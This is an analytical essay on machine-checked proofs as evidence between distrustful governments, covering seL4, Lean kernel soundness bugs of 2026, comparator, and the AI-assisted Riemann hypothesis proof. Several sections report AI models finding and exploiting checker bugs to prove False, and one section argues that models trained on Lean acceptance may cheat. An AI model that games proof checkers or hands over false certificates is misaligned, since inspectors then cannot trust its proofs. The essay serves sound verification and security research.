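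Two parties who agree that a proof is valid can still disagree about what it covers. In the 1980s a British Ministry of Defence laboratory, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for safety-critical uses. It licensed the design to companies including Charter Technologies, and the chip was advertised as having a mathematical proof that it met its specification.

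The proof was partial. Avra Cohn at Cambridge used the proof assistant HOL to connect the chip's top-level specification with a more detailed description, but her work stopped well above the level of individual logic gates. The designers relied largely on other methods, including simulation, for the rest. Cohn warned that a physical device is not the sort of thing anyone can prove correct.

Charter sued the ministry in 1991, alleging that it had misrepresented the extent of the proof. The company went into liquidation before the case came to court, so no judge ruled on what "proved" meant. Both parties were British, had a contract and could read Cohn's published account of what she had proved. Two hostile governments would have no court to go to, so their agreement would need to name the exact theorem, the level of detail at which the proof stops and every assumption below that level.

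### What a distrustful government gains

seL4's code and proofs have been public since 2014. A government that suspects the Australians can download both and rerun the proofs on its own computers. If it also distrusts Isabelle, it can have Isabelle write out the proofs in full for a small separate checker. It can compile the kernel itself and validate the machine code. That takes care of the logic, the checker and the machine, and also of identity, as long as the kernel runs on the government's own hardware.

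A state that relies on seL4's proof still has to study the specifications and the models of C and the processor, and test the hardware by other means. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, began in 2016 by working out how seL4's guarantees fitted its rules for approving secure systems. The NCSC now uses the kernel to keep parts of a computer separate in high-assurance devices, which used to require custom hardware for many government purposes.

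Organisations in both the United States and China build on seL4. DARPA followed HACMS with two more programmes that use it, and the Chinese carmaker NIO has used it in its vehicle operating system, SkyOS. According to the seL4 Foundation, NIO and the American defence contractor Collins Aerospace sat on the same panel at the annual seL4 summit in 2025 to discuss the business case for a verified kernel. Organisations in both countries have also funded work on the same proof, which concerns a version of seL4 for computers that run critical and less critical programs side by side. The seL4 Foundation's *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation* credits XCalibyte, a Chinese software company, with funding an early part of the proof, and a DARPA programme now includes extending it to 64-bit Arm.

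The use of seL4 by both NIO and Collins suggests that an open proof can serve users in rival countries without either having to rely on the other's word, which would be much harder with a closed product from one of those countries. But each side uses the kernel only to protect its own machines, and neither accepts any claim about the other's machines because of it. It is also unclear whether NIO or Collins reran the proofs, and they may simply have trusted the project's reputation.

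Regulators have also begun to give such proofs some weight. June Andronick, who helped verify seL4, proposed adding formal verification to the European Union's draft security standard for operating systems. The drafters have accepted proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality as ways to reduce security risks, although the standard is not yet final. She argues that without this change, the maker of a proved kernel would still have had to produce weaker evidence, such as a scan of its source code for memory errors.

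### Proofs written by AI

Twenty person-years is too much for most software, but AI systems have started to reduce the labour required. The best measurement so far comes from Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore, who used the proof assistant Lean to formalise and verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for financial contracts. A borrow checker rejects programs that could misuse references to data. According to slides from Lean's developers, Sergey produced 39,000 lines in 27 working days with Anthropic's Claude, against an estimated five to six months without it. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, but a person still had to devise new proof strategies.

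If the estimate is right, that is a speed-up of about four or five times, but nobody checked the estimate by repeating the work without AI. At the same rate, the proof specific to seL4 would take between two and three person-years instead of 11. This is only a guess, since a proof about the rules of a language differs a good deal from a proof about 8,700 lines of C.

The journalist Cade Metz reports that start-ups are building AI systems to complete in hours or days verification that takes experts years, but that somebody must first write a formal specification of how the software should behave. For seL4, the abstract specification took about four person-months, a small fraction of the total effort. If proofs come to require much less effort, writing the specification will make up a much larger share of the work.

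A compression program called lean-zip shows both how far AI has come and where the risk remains. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved it correct without human help. One of the main theorems is, in essence:

for all data smaller than one gigabyte, decompress(compress(data)) = data.

The theorem is useful but weaker than it looks. Two programs that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it. It also doesn't cover files that the compressor didn't make, which are the ones an attacker would send.

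In April 2026 the blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, had a Claude agent attack lean-zip. He first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up after learning that the code "had no bugs". The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that test software with many altered inputs, for about 19 hours and more than 105 million runs. It found no memory errors in the verified code but two bugs elsewhere.

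One bug was in the unverified code that reads ZIP archives. The code didn't check the recorded size of an archive's contents, so a 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime requests 24 + *n* bytes of memory. If *n* is 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps round to 23, and the program then tries to read far more data than that memory can hold. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. The false rule that *x* + 8 is always greater than *x*, which could have undermined proof-carrying code, also fails because of wraparound.

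People have also been using AI tools to look for flaws in the parts of seL4 that its proofs do not cover. Version 17.0.0, which followed the July 2026 release, fixed problems in such code and in unverified configurations, and the seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of them. Inspectors could use the same tools, and so could anyone trying to break into a certified system, and both could use a published list of assumptions to decide where to look.

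## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, July 2026

The bugs that AI agents found in lean-zip and seL4 were in code that no proof covered, but in July 2026 a bug turned up in a program that checks proofs. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar, co-author of a verified checker called Candle, published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced in Lean with AI's help. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey had written separately in another programming language.

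The Collatz conjecture says that any whole number above zero will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly apply one rule, which is to halve the number if it is even and otherwise triple it and add one. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Mathematicians have worked on the conjecture for nearly a century without finding a proof or an exception, so a genuine disproof would have been major news.

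### How Lean handles a proof

Lean users write proofs in a source file with abbreviations and calls to proof-search routines. A part of Lean called the elaborator expands the file into explicit expressions, which the kernel then checks. In Lean's logic, a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type, so the kernel checks a proof by testing whether each part of the expression has the type its surroundings require. The elaborator is outside the trusted base because the kernel should reject any bad expression the elaborator produces.

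That is enough for a user who makes honest mistakes. A hostile author has more options, because a Lean file can contain metaprograms, which run while Lean reads the file and can change how it reads the rest. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an essay by formal-methods practitioners Max and Thomas, lists some of the tricks. A file can redefine the word "theorem", run code when another file imports it, or tamper with the copy of Lean on the reader's disk. An inspector who opened a rival's certificate in Lean would be running the rival's software. Lean's official guide to validating proofs classifies both unreviewed AI-generated proofs and code written to deceive as malicious.

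A deception can also be much simpler. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives a two-line example. The first line redefines "+" between natural numbers as multiplication. The second states the theorem 1 + 0 = 0, which Lean proves because 1 × 0 is 0. The proof is valid and depends on no suspicious axiom. Lean builds the file without errors, a separate tool that reruns the kernel accepts it, and the theorem prints as "1 + 0 = 0". As Rute points out, this isn't a soundness bug, but none of the official tools of the time caught it.

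Here the derivation is fine and the trouble is with Pollack's second question, which theorem it proves. A tool called comparator deals with this by having the receiver write the statement. It works in three steps:

1. The receiver writes a "challenge" file containing the theorem, with "sorry" in place of the proof, and lists the axioms that the proof may use.
2. Comparator processes the sender's "solution" file in a sandbox, an enclosure that keeps a program away from the rest of the computer, and exports the result to a plain text file.
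3. Outside the sandbox, it tests that the exported theorem matches the receiver's and that the proof uses only the permitted axioms, and gives the proof to Lean's kernel. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the user can have nanoda check it as well.

In the receiver's file, "+" still means addition, so Rute's theorem would not match and comparator would reject it. The exported file matters just as much, because it holds only definitions and expressions and nothing in it can run. Böving (2026) writes that comparator treats everything the sender supplies as malicious, including the compiled files that Lean normally loads straight into memory. An early description of the tool, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *Comparator*, warned that nobody had yet tested these defences independently.

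Comparator doesn't protect a receiver who writes the wrong challenge. In a discussion that began with bounties for proofs, Rute and Hernández (2025) considered whether someone with a reason to trick Lean can always do so. Hernández thought so, but she distinguished proofs that abuse the software from theorems that aren't the ones people wanted. Comparator reduces both risks, but it reduces the second only as far as the receiver understands the subject.

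### Three days in July

Kumar's file contained no "sorry", and Lean reported that the proof depended on no axioms. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that can never be true, and reported the bug. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, later wrote a postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. According to the postmortem, the developers had a fix one hour after the report. A corrected version of Lean came out the same day.

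The flaw was in how Lean's kernel checked data types defined by users. A type may take parameters, so that a list of numbers and a list of names are the same type with different parameters. A definition can also ignore a parameter. For example, a type of labelled box might store a number and take a label as a parameter but never use it. A user could then define a new type that refers to itself inside such a label, much as one might define a family tree using lists of smaller family trees. To handle this nesting, the kernel creates a helper type by copying the box's definition and filling in the parameters. Because the definition never uses the label, the label does not appear in the copy, and the kernel did not check it anywhere else. An attacker could put a nonsensical expression there, one that treats one kind of data as another, and use it to derive a contradiction.

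The elaborator does check the label, so writing the bad definition in an ordinary source file produces an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Only a metaprogram that passes the definition directly to the kernel avoids this check. For this one mistake, the elaborator was stricter than the kernel, even though people are supposed to rely only on the kernel.

Nanoda checked the label too, but its older versions had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted a field from a record, they did not verify the name of the record's type. Jeremy Chen had reported this, and a fix had come out a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's proof used an expression that the older versions wrongly accepted, and placed it in the one spot that Lean's kernel did not check.

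Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026 acknowledge that an attacker could exploit the bug even when someone uses comparator. The export keeps the bad definition, and comparator then relies on the official kernel. Adding nanoda would have stopped this file, but only with a newly updated copy. Lean4Lean, a checker written in Lean, did not help because its developers had copied its treatment of data types from the official kernel.

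Kumar believes the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested instead that models had just become strong enough to find bugs of this kind. If the model had used the report, that would be bad news for anyone slow to update, since an attacker can learn from a public bug report exactly what an old checker will accept.

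### More bugs within a month

Six days before that fix, Lean's developers had released a fix for a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. After the Collatz case, people searched harder for bugs, and two more releases with soundness fixes followed in August. The table shows selected entries from Lean's release notes for 22 July, 28 July, 10 August and 21 August.

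| Fixed | Flaw | Other defences |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | A definition with hidden contents could include a variable that nobody had defined | Comparator blocks the attack |
| 28 July | Unused parameters escaped type checking | Comparator alone does not help, but current nanoda does |
| 10 August | The kernel failed to recognise that some types might be statements | Comparator alone does not help, but nanoda does |
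| 21 August | Whether two expressions counted as equal could depend on earlier comparisons | Nanoda rejects both known exploits |
| 21 August | A test for whether something is a statement gave "no" for certain malformed expressions | Nanoda accepted the false proof too |
| 21 August | A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow and corrupt memory | Nanoda does not use that runtime |

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the equality bug, using the company's internal models. The kernel's equality test is conservative and sometimes rejects two expressions that are equal. To save time, the kernel also kept groups of expressions that it had already matched. If it had matched *a* with *b* and *b* with *c*, it would treat *a* and *c* as equal, even where a direct comparison would have failed. Equality should work that way, but the shortcut meant that the kernel could give different results for the same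 comparison at different times. An OpenAI agent produced two separate proofs of False that exploited this inconsistency.

The bug that nanoda also failed to catch is more worrying. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so it must prevent anyone from extracting data from a proof. Otherwise someone could store 0 in one proof and 1 in another, extract them and conclude that 0 = 1. The kernel enforces this ban only when a test identifies something as a statement, and malformed expressions could get past that test. The developers corrected the test, then had to correct a second copy elsewhere in the kernel. Selsam submitted an exploit for this bug too, which an OpenAI model had generated.

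The overflowing counter is another wraparound error in Lean's runtime, like the one found through lean-zip. Lean counts the references to each object in memory to determine when to delete it. The counter had 32 bits, and a program could overflow it by creating enough references on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Lean would then delete an object that was still in use. The August release also replaced an outdated copy of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with large numbers, because older versions can give wrong results in rare cases. Either fault could have led the official checker to accept something false, though neither is in the rules of Lean's logic.

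### An implementation slip, or too large a kernel?

In his postmortem, de Moura calls the Collatz bug an implementation error and "not a hole in Lean's meta-theory", meaning that the logic is sound but the program failed to follow it. He concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs. His account of the July bug holds up, since the repair added a missing check and no theorem about Lean's logic had to change. In terms of the seven conditions, the failure was in the checker rather than the logic.

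The August bugs weaken his second point, since one false proof got past both programs without relying on an out-of-date copy. The distinction between the logic and the program is also problematic. Thomas would like Lean to have a complete written theory instead of one defined by "whatever the kernel accepts". Nested data types, where the July bug was, are among the last parts of Lean that the Lean4Lean project has yet to formalise, so it is harder to say what the program failed to follow there.

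In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic, Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, objected to how much Lean builds into its kernel. He said he was not gloating, since Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for data types and for recursive functions over them, while Isabelle/HOL's does not. When a user declares a data type in Isabelle/HOL, software outside the kernel constructs it from simpler notions and proves that it has the right properties, and the kernel checks that proof like any other. A bug in this software normally produces an error message, not a false theorem.

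The evidence fits Paulson's complaint fairly well. The July bug was in the code for nested data types, and the exploits of the equality bug also relied on data types. Lean's developers have taken a step toward addressing his complaint with Breitner's lean-inductive-models, which translates data types into simpler forms that a kernel for a simpler logic could check. It catches both of the OpenAI agent's exploits. But a smaller kernel would not have prevented everything in the table. The undefined variable in a hidden definition did not involve data types, and a memory fault in the runtime can affect a kernel of any size. The larger kernel also benefits Lean's users, because it can run programs as part of a proof.

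Mathematicians may reasonably prefer that convenience, since they can correct a false theorem later. An inspector would probably do better with a small logic because, as with foundational proof-carrying code, the host does most of the extra work.

### A proof generator that looks for holes

De Moura expects more of these bugs. Brossard (2026), in the security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, quotes him: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." The usual argument for machine-checked proof is that, with a perfect checker, the generator's ability doesn't matter because every proof must pass the same check. But a more capable generator is also better at finding flaws in an imperfect checker, and proving False may be easier for it than proving that a complicated system is safe.

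An AI could exploit a soundness bug in a proof checker without being told to. Max argues that companies will train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, and that such training regularly produces models that cheat. He notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI's models found all their soundness bugs in a deliberate search or found some while cheating in training. A host might therefore hand over a false certificate in good faith, because its own copy of the same faulty checker had accepted the proof.

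People caught Kumar's proof quickly, partly because the result was so surprising. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, everyone who reviewed the proof could tell that it was a cheat, and so could Claude. A certificate that a power-grid controller never sends a forbidden command would surprise nobody. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, shows Lean 4.33.1, released on 21 August, marking a bogus proof of a true theorem as checked. The theorem itself would not have made a reader suspicious, but the proof's length might have, because it fits in a screenshot and Anthropic's formalisation of the same theorem runs to 13 million lines.

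A proof's length could also help a cheat. Max has bet Thomas $256 that a false AI-generated proof of an important result will pass comparator within a year and then survive at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. Although he took the other side, Thomas worries about a small exploit inside a very large proof, now that language models can easily write 100 million lines.

He is optimistic because such tricks are brittle. The bad definition in Kumar's file passed the kernel, but it fails when written out as ordinary source code and fed back to Lean, and it causes an error when displayed interactively. An inspector could run dozens of such tests on the exported file. None of them would have to be trustworthy, because a test that can only raise an alarm cannot make a bad certificate acceptable and can at worst waste time on a good one.

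Unlike the open Lean community, the inspector can also keep a checker secret. Kumar's proof passed both Lean and nanoda, which anyone can download and test with false proofs as often as they like. A host that had never seen the inspector's private checker would have to guess at its bugs. If the private checker rejected a certificate, the inspector could point to the offending step and both sides could examine it by hand, so secrecy need not lead to arbitrary refusals. A secret checker would work less well if the programmers on both sides had learned from the same public code, as Lean4Lean's inherited bug shows.

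Gopinathan reported his discovery in public, but a government might not. It would have reason to keep secret a soundness bug in a checker that the other side relies on, just as it would a weakness in the other side's computers, and the host would need to use the bug only once.

### When a checker turns out to be unsound

Finding a soundness bug does not make certified systems more dangerous. Most of the proofs that the faulty checker accepted are probably fine, but nobody can tell which ones from the old verdicts alone. Brossard gives the example of Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, whose highest level requires a mathematical proof that a design matches its specification. He argues that if someone had used Lean for that proof, the evidence would be in doubt until they had checked it again with a corrected kernel. He advises organisations that use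 Lean for security-critical work to re-check their existing proofs.

An inspector can re-check a proof only if they have kept all of it, preferably as an exported file. Source files can stop working when the proof software changes. The release of 10 August, for instance, changed how some proof-search routines compare types, and according to its notes, old files may need repairs. An exported proof no longer depends on those routines.

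Four releases with soundness fixes came out between 22 July and 21 August, so a careful inspector would have rechecked the archive four times in a month. That is a nuisance for ordinary proofs, but rechecking one as big as the Pythagorean triples proof would be a serious expense each time.

An old certificate may also fail the new check even though its proof is valid. Since 21 August, Lean's kernel has by default rejected any single number that takes up more than 128 megabytes, to prevent an attacker from using one to exhaust the machine. A proof that needs a larger number will fail until someone raises the limit. A failure therefore doesn't always prove that the host cheated, though the host can't expect the inspector to keep accepting a certificate that no longer passes.

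Two governments would have to agree in advance how long the host has to supply a new proof and whether the system may keep running until then. If it must stop at once, either side could shut down the other's systems by publishing a bug it had kept secret. If it may keep running indefinitely, a host with a false certificate loses nothing when the inspector finds the bug.

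## The Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, three months after the last of those fixes, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted on his website a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, far too much for anyone to read. A day later, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, said they had "full confidence" in it. This is the largest test so far of whether people will accept an AI-assisted proof that no person has read.

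Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859. The problem is to find where the zeta function, which turns one complex number into another, equals zero. Riemann guessed that this happens only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at numbers whose real part is ½. The answer determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

Sceptics had reasons to distrust the source. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Anthropic floated on the Nasdaq in the same week. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and said that a cynical reading of it was false. He published a four-page note but no readable proof. In a footnote he admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense".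 He also had to apologise for a joke about a 250,000-page figure attached to the proof. None of this affected the checking, because the checkers read only the Lean files.

### What people checked

The two communities published a joint statement, which Mint (2026) quotes at length. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also published a log of his own checks. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) summarises that log in Japanese and gives some of the running times. Together with later reports, this summary shows how far the work had got by 22 November.

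| Check | Result by 22 November |
|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 files | No errors |
| Lean's official kernel, file by file | Accepted all of them |
| nanoda, on the complete export | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| con-leche, on the complete export | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| Lean4Lean, file by file | Accepted all, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps |
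| Lean's official kernel, on the complete export | Still running |
| One end-to-end check of the whole process | Still running |

Dozens of people had recompiled the files without errors, according to unwire.hk. Recompiling is the weakest of these checks against a hostile author. Comparator's instructions on Reservoir, Lean's package index, warn users not to compile the sender's files beforehand, because doing so could let the sender tamper with the user's copy of the theorem. The communities therefore also ran their checkers on an inert export of the proof, as comparator does.

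The times in the table don't show that con-leche is the faster program, because it may have run on more processor cores. The two checkers need nearly the same amount of processor time on the export of Mathlib. Alpöge's work began in earnest on 6 October and reached its main result in mid-November, while nanoda checked the proof in less than half an hour. The Pythagorean triples proof, however, took years of processor time to check, so a proof's importance and the number of lines in its source are poor predictors of how long it takes to check.

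Sutherland also looked for hidden assumptions. The main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which are routine in ordinary Lean mathematics and don't involve the zeta function. The first, propext, is that two statements are equal if each implies the other. The second, Quot.sound, lets mathematicians treat related objects as one, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction. The third, Classical.choice, lets them pick an element from any nonempty collection.

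That left Pollack's second question, which theorem the files prove. Two separate comparison tools confirmed that the five main theorems match the intended statements, and that the one called the Riemann hypothesis is the statement already in Mathlib. Another of the five generalises it to a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. *Гипотеза Римана*, a Russian report on the checks, notes that the theorems don't cover the wider classes of functions for which mathematicians expect a similar result.

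The two jobs still running on 22 November would have added fairly little evidence, because the official kernel had already accepted every file separately and two other checkers had accepted the complete export. It is unclear whether either job has finished since.

### The Clay Institute's two years

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution, and on 22 November its website still listed the problem as "Unsolved". Under its rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept the result. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement one of "historic significance" but had not decided whether Alpöge should get the prize. "The rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era," he said. International Business Times Australia reports that any award must wait until formal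 verification is complete.

Mathematicians' reservations were mostly about understanding the proof. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields medalist, was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human fully understands it yet. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft that explains the methods.

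An inspector does not need mathematicians to understand the proof, but if they extract an argument they can follow on paper, it will confirm the result without relying on Lean. Two years is a long time to wait for that argument, though, when the certified system may change every few months.

### What a verified checker proves

After the events of July and August, the obvious worry was that the 17 million lines contained a false step in a form that some checker would miss. The joint statement's main answer was to use verified checkers. It says that con-leche and con-ron have both been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof.

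A proof like this could establish either of two things:

- *Faithfulness.* The checker accepts only what Lean's rules allow. This would exclude mistakes like the one in July.
- *Truth.* Whatever the checker accepts is true. This requires faithfulness and also that the rules themselves never lead to a contradiction.

According to Mint, the proofs address concerns about flaws in Lean's underlying logic, so they are probably meant to establish truth.

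That is more than the best-known project of this kind had achieved at the start of the year. In *Lean4Lean*, Mario Carneiro wrote a checker for Lean in Lean so that he could prove theorems about it. He formalised Lean's logic and proved parts of the checker correct, and the work exposed a soundness bug. But according to the abstract of a January 2026 talk, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), nobody had yet formalised the proof that Lean's logic is sound. If con-leche and con-ron come with complete proofs, they overtook Lean4Lean within ten months. With proofs this new, an inspector should read the final theorems very carefully before relying on them.

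A proof of truth must either assume something stronger than the logic it justifies or cover only part of that logic. By Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic strong enough for basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Suppose someone used Lean's logic, with nothing added, to prove that a certain checker never accepts a proof of a contradiction and that it accepts every valid Lean proof. Together, these results would prove in Lean that Lean is consistent, which is possible only if Lean is inconsistent, and then its proofs would be worthless.

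Mathematicians know fairly precisely what someone has to assume to trust Lean's logic. Benjamin Werner and Carneiro showed that it is consistent if and only if ordinary set theory remains consistent after adding infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sets so large that the usual axioms can't prove they exist. A government's own mathematicians can decide whether to accept that assumption without asking the host.

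If Lean's logic is consistent, a valid Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis were false, a finite calculation could show it, and Lean could carry out that calculation. Lean would then prove both the hypothesis and its negation, which a consistent logic cannot do. The same reasoning covers a certificate that a program never sends a forbidden command, because any violation would be a finite run of the program, which Lean could reproduce step by step.

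Some tool must also check the proof that con-leche is correct. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website that tests checkers for Lean, includes a large test file named "con-leche", which is presumably an export of con-leche's own library. Con-leche accepts the file, but a faulty checker might also accept a faulty proof of its own correctness. Acceptance by the official kernel, nanoda and many other checkers is better evidence. The proof also doesn't cover the machine that runs con-leche. Con-leche is a Lean program, so it relies on Lean's runtime, where the two overflow bugs were. Con-ron is written in Rust and avoids that runtime.

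### Thirty-six entries, fewer checkers

The other argument for the proof is that many checkers accepted it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual form of this argument, that a bug in one version of Lean's kernel "is unlikely to be present in another". Lean's developers encourage people to write more kernels. In slides from June, Lean (2026) says that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

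In late November the Arena listed 36 entries, written in languages from Rust to COBOL. It gives each entry 97 invalid proofs to reject and 150 valid ones to accept. Twenty-seven entries, including Lean4Lean, accepted none of the invalid proofs, though Lean4Lean also rejected seven valid ones.

But the 36 checkers are not all independent. Kefir and kefir-wasm are the same version of one program for two platforms, and "official" and "official-nightly" are two releases of Lean's own kernel. Counting entries with a shared name only once leaves 28. Con-leche, con-ron and con-agua have different names but probably share a design, since each declines three of the invalid tests and six of the valid ones. Other connections are harder to see from a list. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an entry from earlier in the year as a fork of nanoda, meaning its author started from nanoda's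 code. Forking is common enough that another author describes a checker as "Not a nanoda fork" in Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"*.

Even programs with no code in common can fail on the same inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities work separately from the same specification to write a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs.

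Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as often as if their failures had been independent. On some inputs, eight failed at once. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different people made mistakes in the same places.

The Arena has a similar example. Six entries wrongly accept the same invalid proof, a test called rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested. Two of the six are versions of one program and two are versions of another, so the six amount to about four separate designs. Taking one entry from each, they wrongly accept two, two, three and four of the 97 invalid proofs. If their mistakes fell at random, the expected number of tests that fooled all four would be

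97 × (2/97) × (2/97) × (3/97) × (4/97) ≈ 1/19,000.

The calculation exaggerates somewhat, because the four were picked after the fact and people write such tests to probe known weak points. Still, it is hard to believe the mistakes are unrelated. As its name suggests, the test involves nested data types, which also caused the July bug. The checkers named in reports on the Riemann proof all reject the test, and none of the six entries is among them.

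To see how much shared failures matter, suppose that each checker has a 1 in 100 chance of accepting a particular false proof. In one case, the checkers fail independently. In the other, a tenth of that risk comes from a cause common to all of them, such as a rule that everyone misreads, and the rest is independent.

| Number of checkers | Chance that all accept, if independent | Chance that all accept, if a tenth of the risk is shared |
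|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

In the shared case, the second checker helps a great deal and the rest hardly at all. Even a hundred checkers would not bring the chance below 1 in 1,000. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever some of the risk is shared. The calculation assumes that false proofs turn up by chance. A hostile generator would search for a false proof that every checker accepts, and two checkers had already accepted the false July proof.

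An inspector who already has two or three checkers should therefore spend more effort on removing shared causes of error than on adding another checker. A verified checker helps because its remaining weaknesses, in the theorem about it and the machine it runs on, differ from those of other checkers. Translating the proof into a simpler logic would also help. A second export program written from scratch would help because a mistake in the export could affect every checker that reads it.

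AI may add a new shared cause of error. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*, AI agents wrote that entire checker with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The checker wrongly accepts two of the invalid proofs. Nobody relied on it for the Riemann hypothesis, but it shows how one company's AI could write both a proof and a program that checks it. If the model gets one of Lean's rules wrong, the same error could appear in both. An inspector who has an AI write their checker should at least use a different model from the one that wrote the host's proof.

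The Arena also helps improve checkers. Its archive of invalid proofs, which every author can test against, nearly doubled between June and late November. Nanoda had once accepted two of the older proofs, one of them because it compared the rules in a file with themselves instead of with rules it had worked out itself. Those bugs have been fixed. For an inspector, the drawback of public tests is that if every author corrects the same known errors, the remaining errors are more likely to be ones that nobody has thought of, and several checkers may share them.

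### A statement older than its proof

People could agree on the result within a day partly because they had no need to argue about what it said. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is one sentence:

for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* ≠ 1 and *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is ½.

It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, while a function in Lean must return something for every input.

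A mathematician can confirm that Mathlib's ζ is the right function without reading its long and technical construction. Mathlib contains proofs that ζ equals 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … wherever that sum converges, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties. Sutherland also tested whether other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis could be proved from Alpöge's result. If the definition were wrong, some of those proofs would probably have failed.

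The definition was also older than the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement in March of that year, a year and a half before Alpöge's work began in earnest. By August 2026, a workshop file from the American Institute of Mathematics listed the hypothesis as an open problem, with Mathlib's definition and "sorry" in place of a proof. The file was, in effect, a challenge file for comparator, and nobody could have shaped it to suit the proof because the proof did not exist yet.

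A safety specification would have none of these advantages. Someone, probably the host's own engineers, would have to write it for the occasion, and experts still disagree about what it should contain. An inspector could regain some of the protection by insisting that both governments agree on a final text before the host starts its proof.

Mathematics also has no deployed object to inspect. The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, whereas a proof about a deployed computer system would require someone to visit a data centre to check that the system in use is the one in the file and that nobody is hiding a second one.

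## Huawei's code in Britain: is the inspected program the one that runs?

Huawei, a Chinese company, supplied much of the equipment in Britain's phone and broadband networks. In November 2010 it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where staff under British government oversight read the company's source code and looked for weaknesses. However, the networks might have been running a different program from the one the staff inspected. The staff were reviewing code rather than checking formal proofs, but a proof about the source code would have had the same limitation.

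### Who controlled the centre

Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget, but the British government decided who could work there. Permanent staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and in 2017 three new recruits failed to get it and had to leave. From 2014 an Oversight Board reported on the centre every year. The head of the NCSC chaired it, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy. The accountants Ernst & Young checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering, and found no major concerns. Huawei also worried about secrecy, and its headquarters inspected the centre's new building before agreeing that all of the company's source code could be kept there.

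By the end of 2018 the centre had 38 staff, and it evaluated 39 products that year. Staff normally reported flaws to the NCSC, the network operators and Huawei at the same time, but in 2019 they withheld details of a nationally significant vulnerability from Huawei until Britain had dealt with it.

### Nine years to match eight builds

Network equipment runs a binary, the machine code that a compiler and other tools build from source code. To show that they had read the right source, the centre's staff had to build it themselves and get a binary equivalent to the one Huawei distributed. The two could differ slightly, for example in a recorded date, but someone had to explain every difference. The reports call this binary equivalence.

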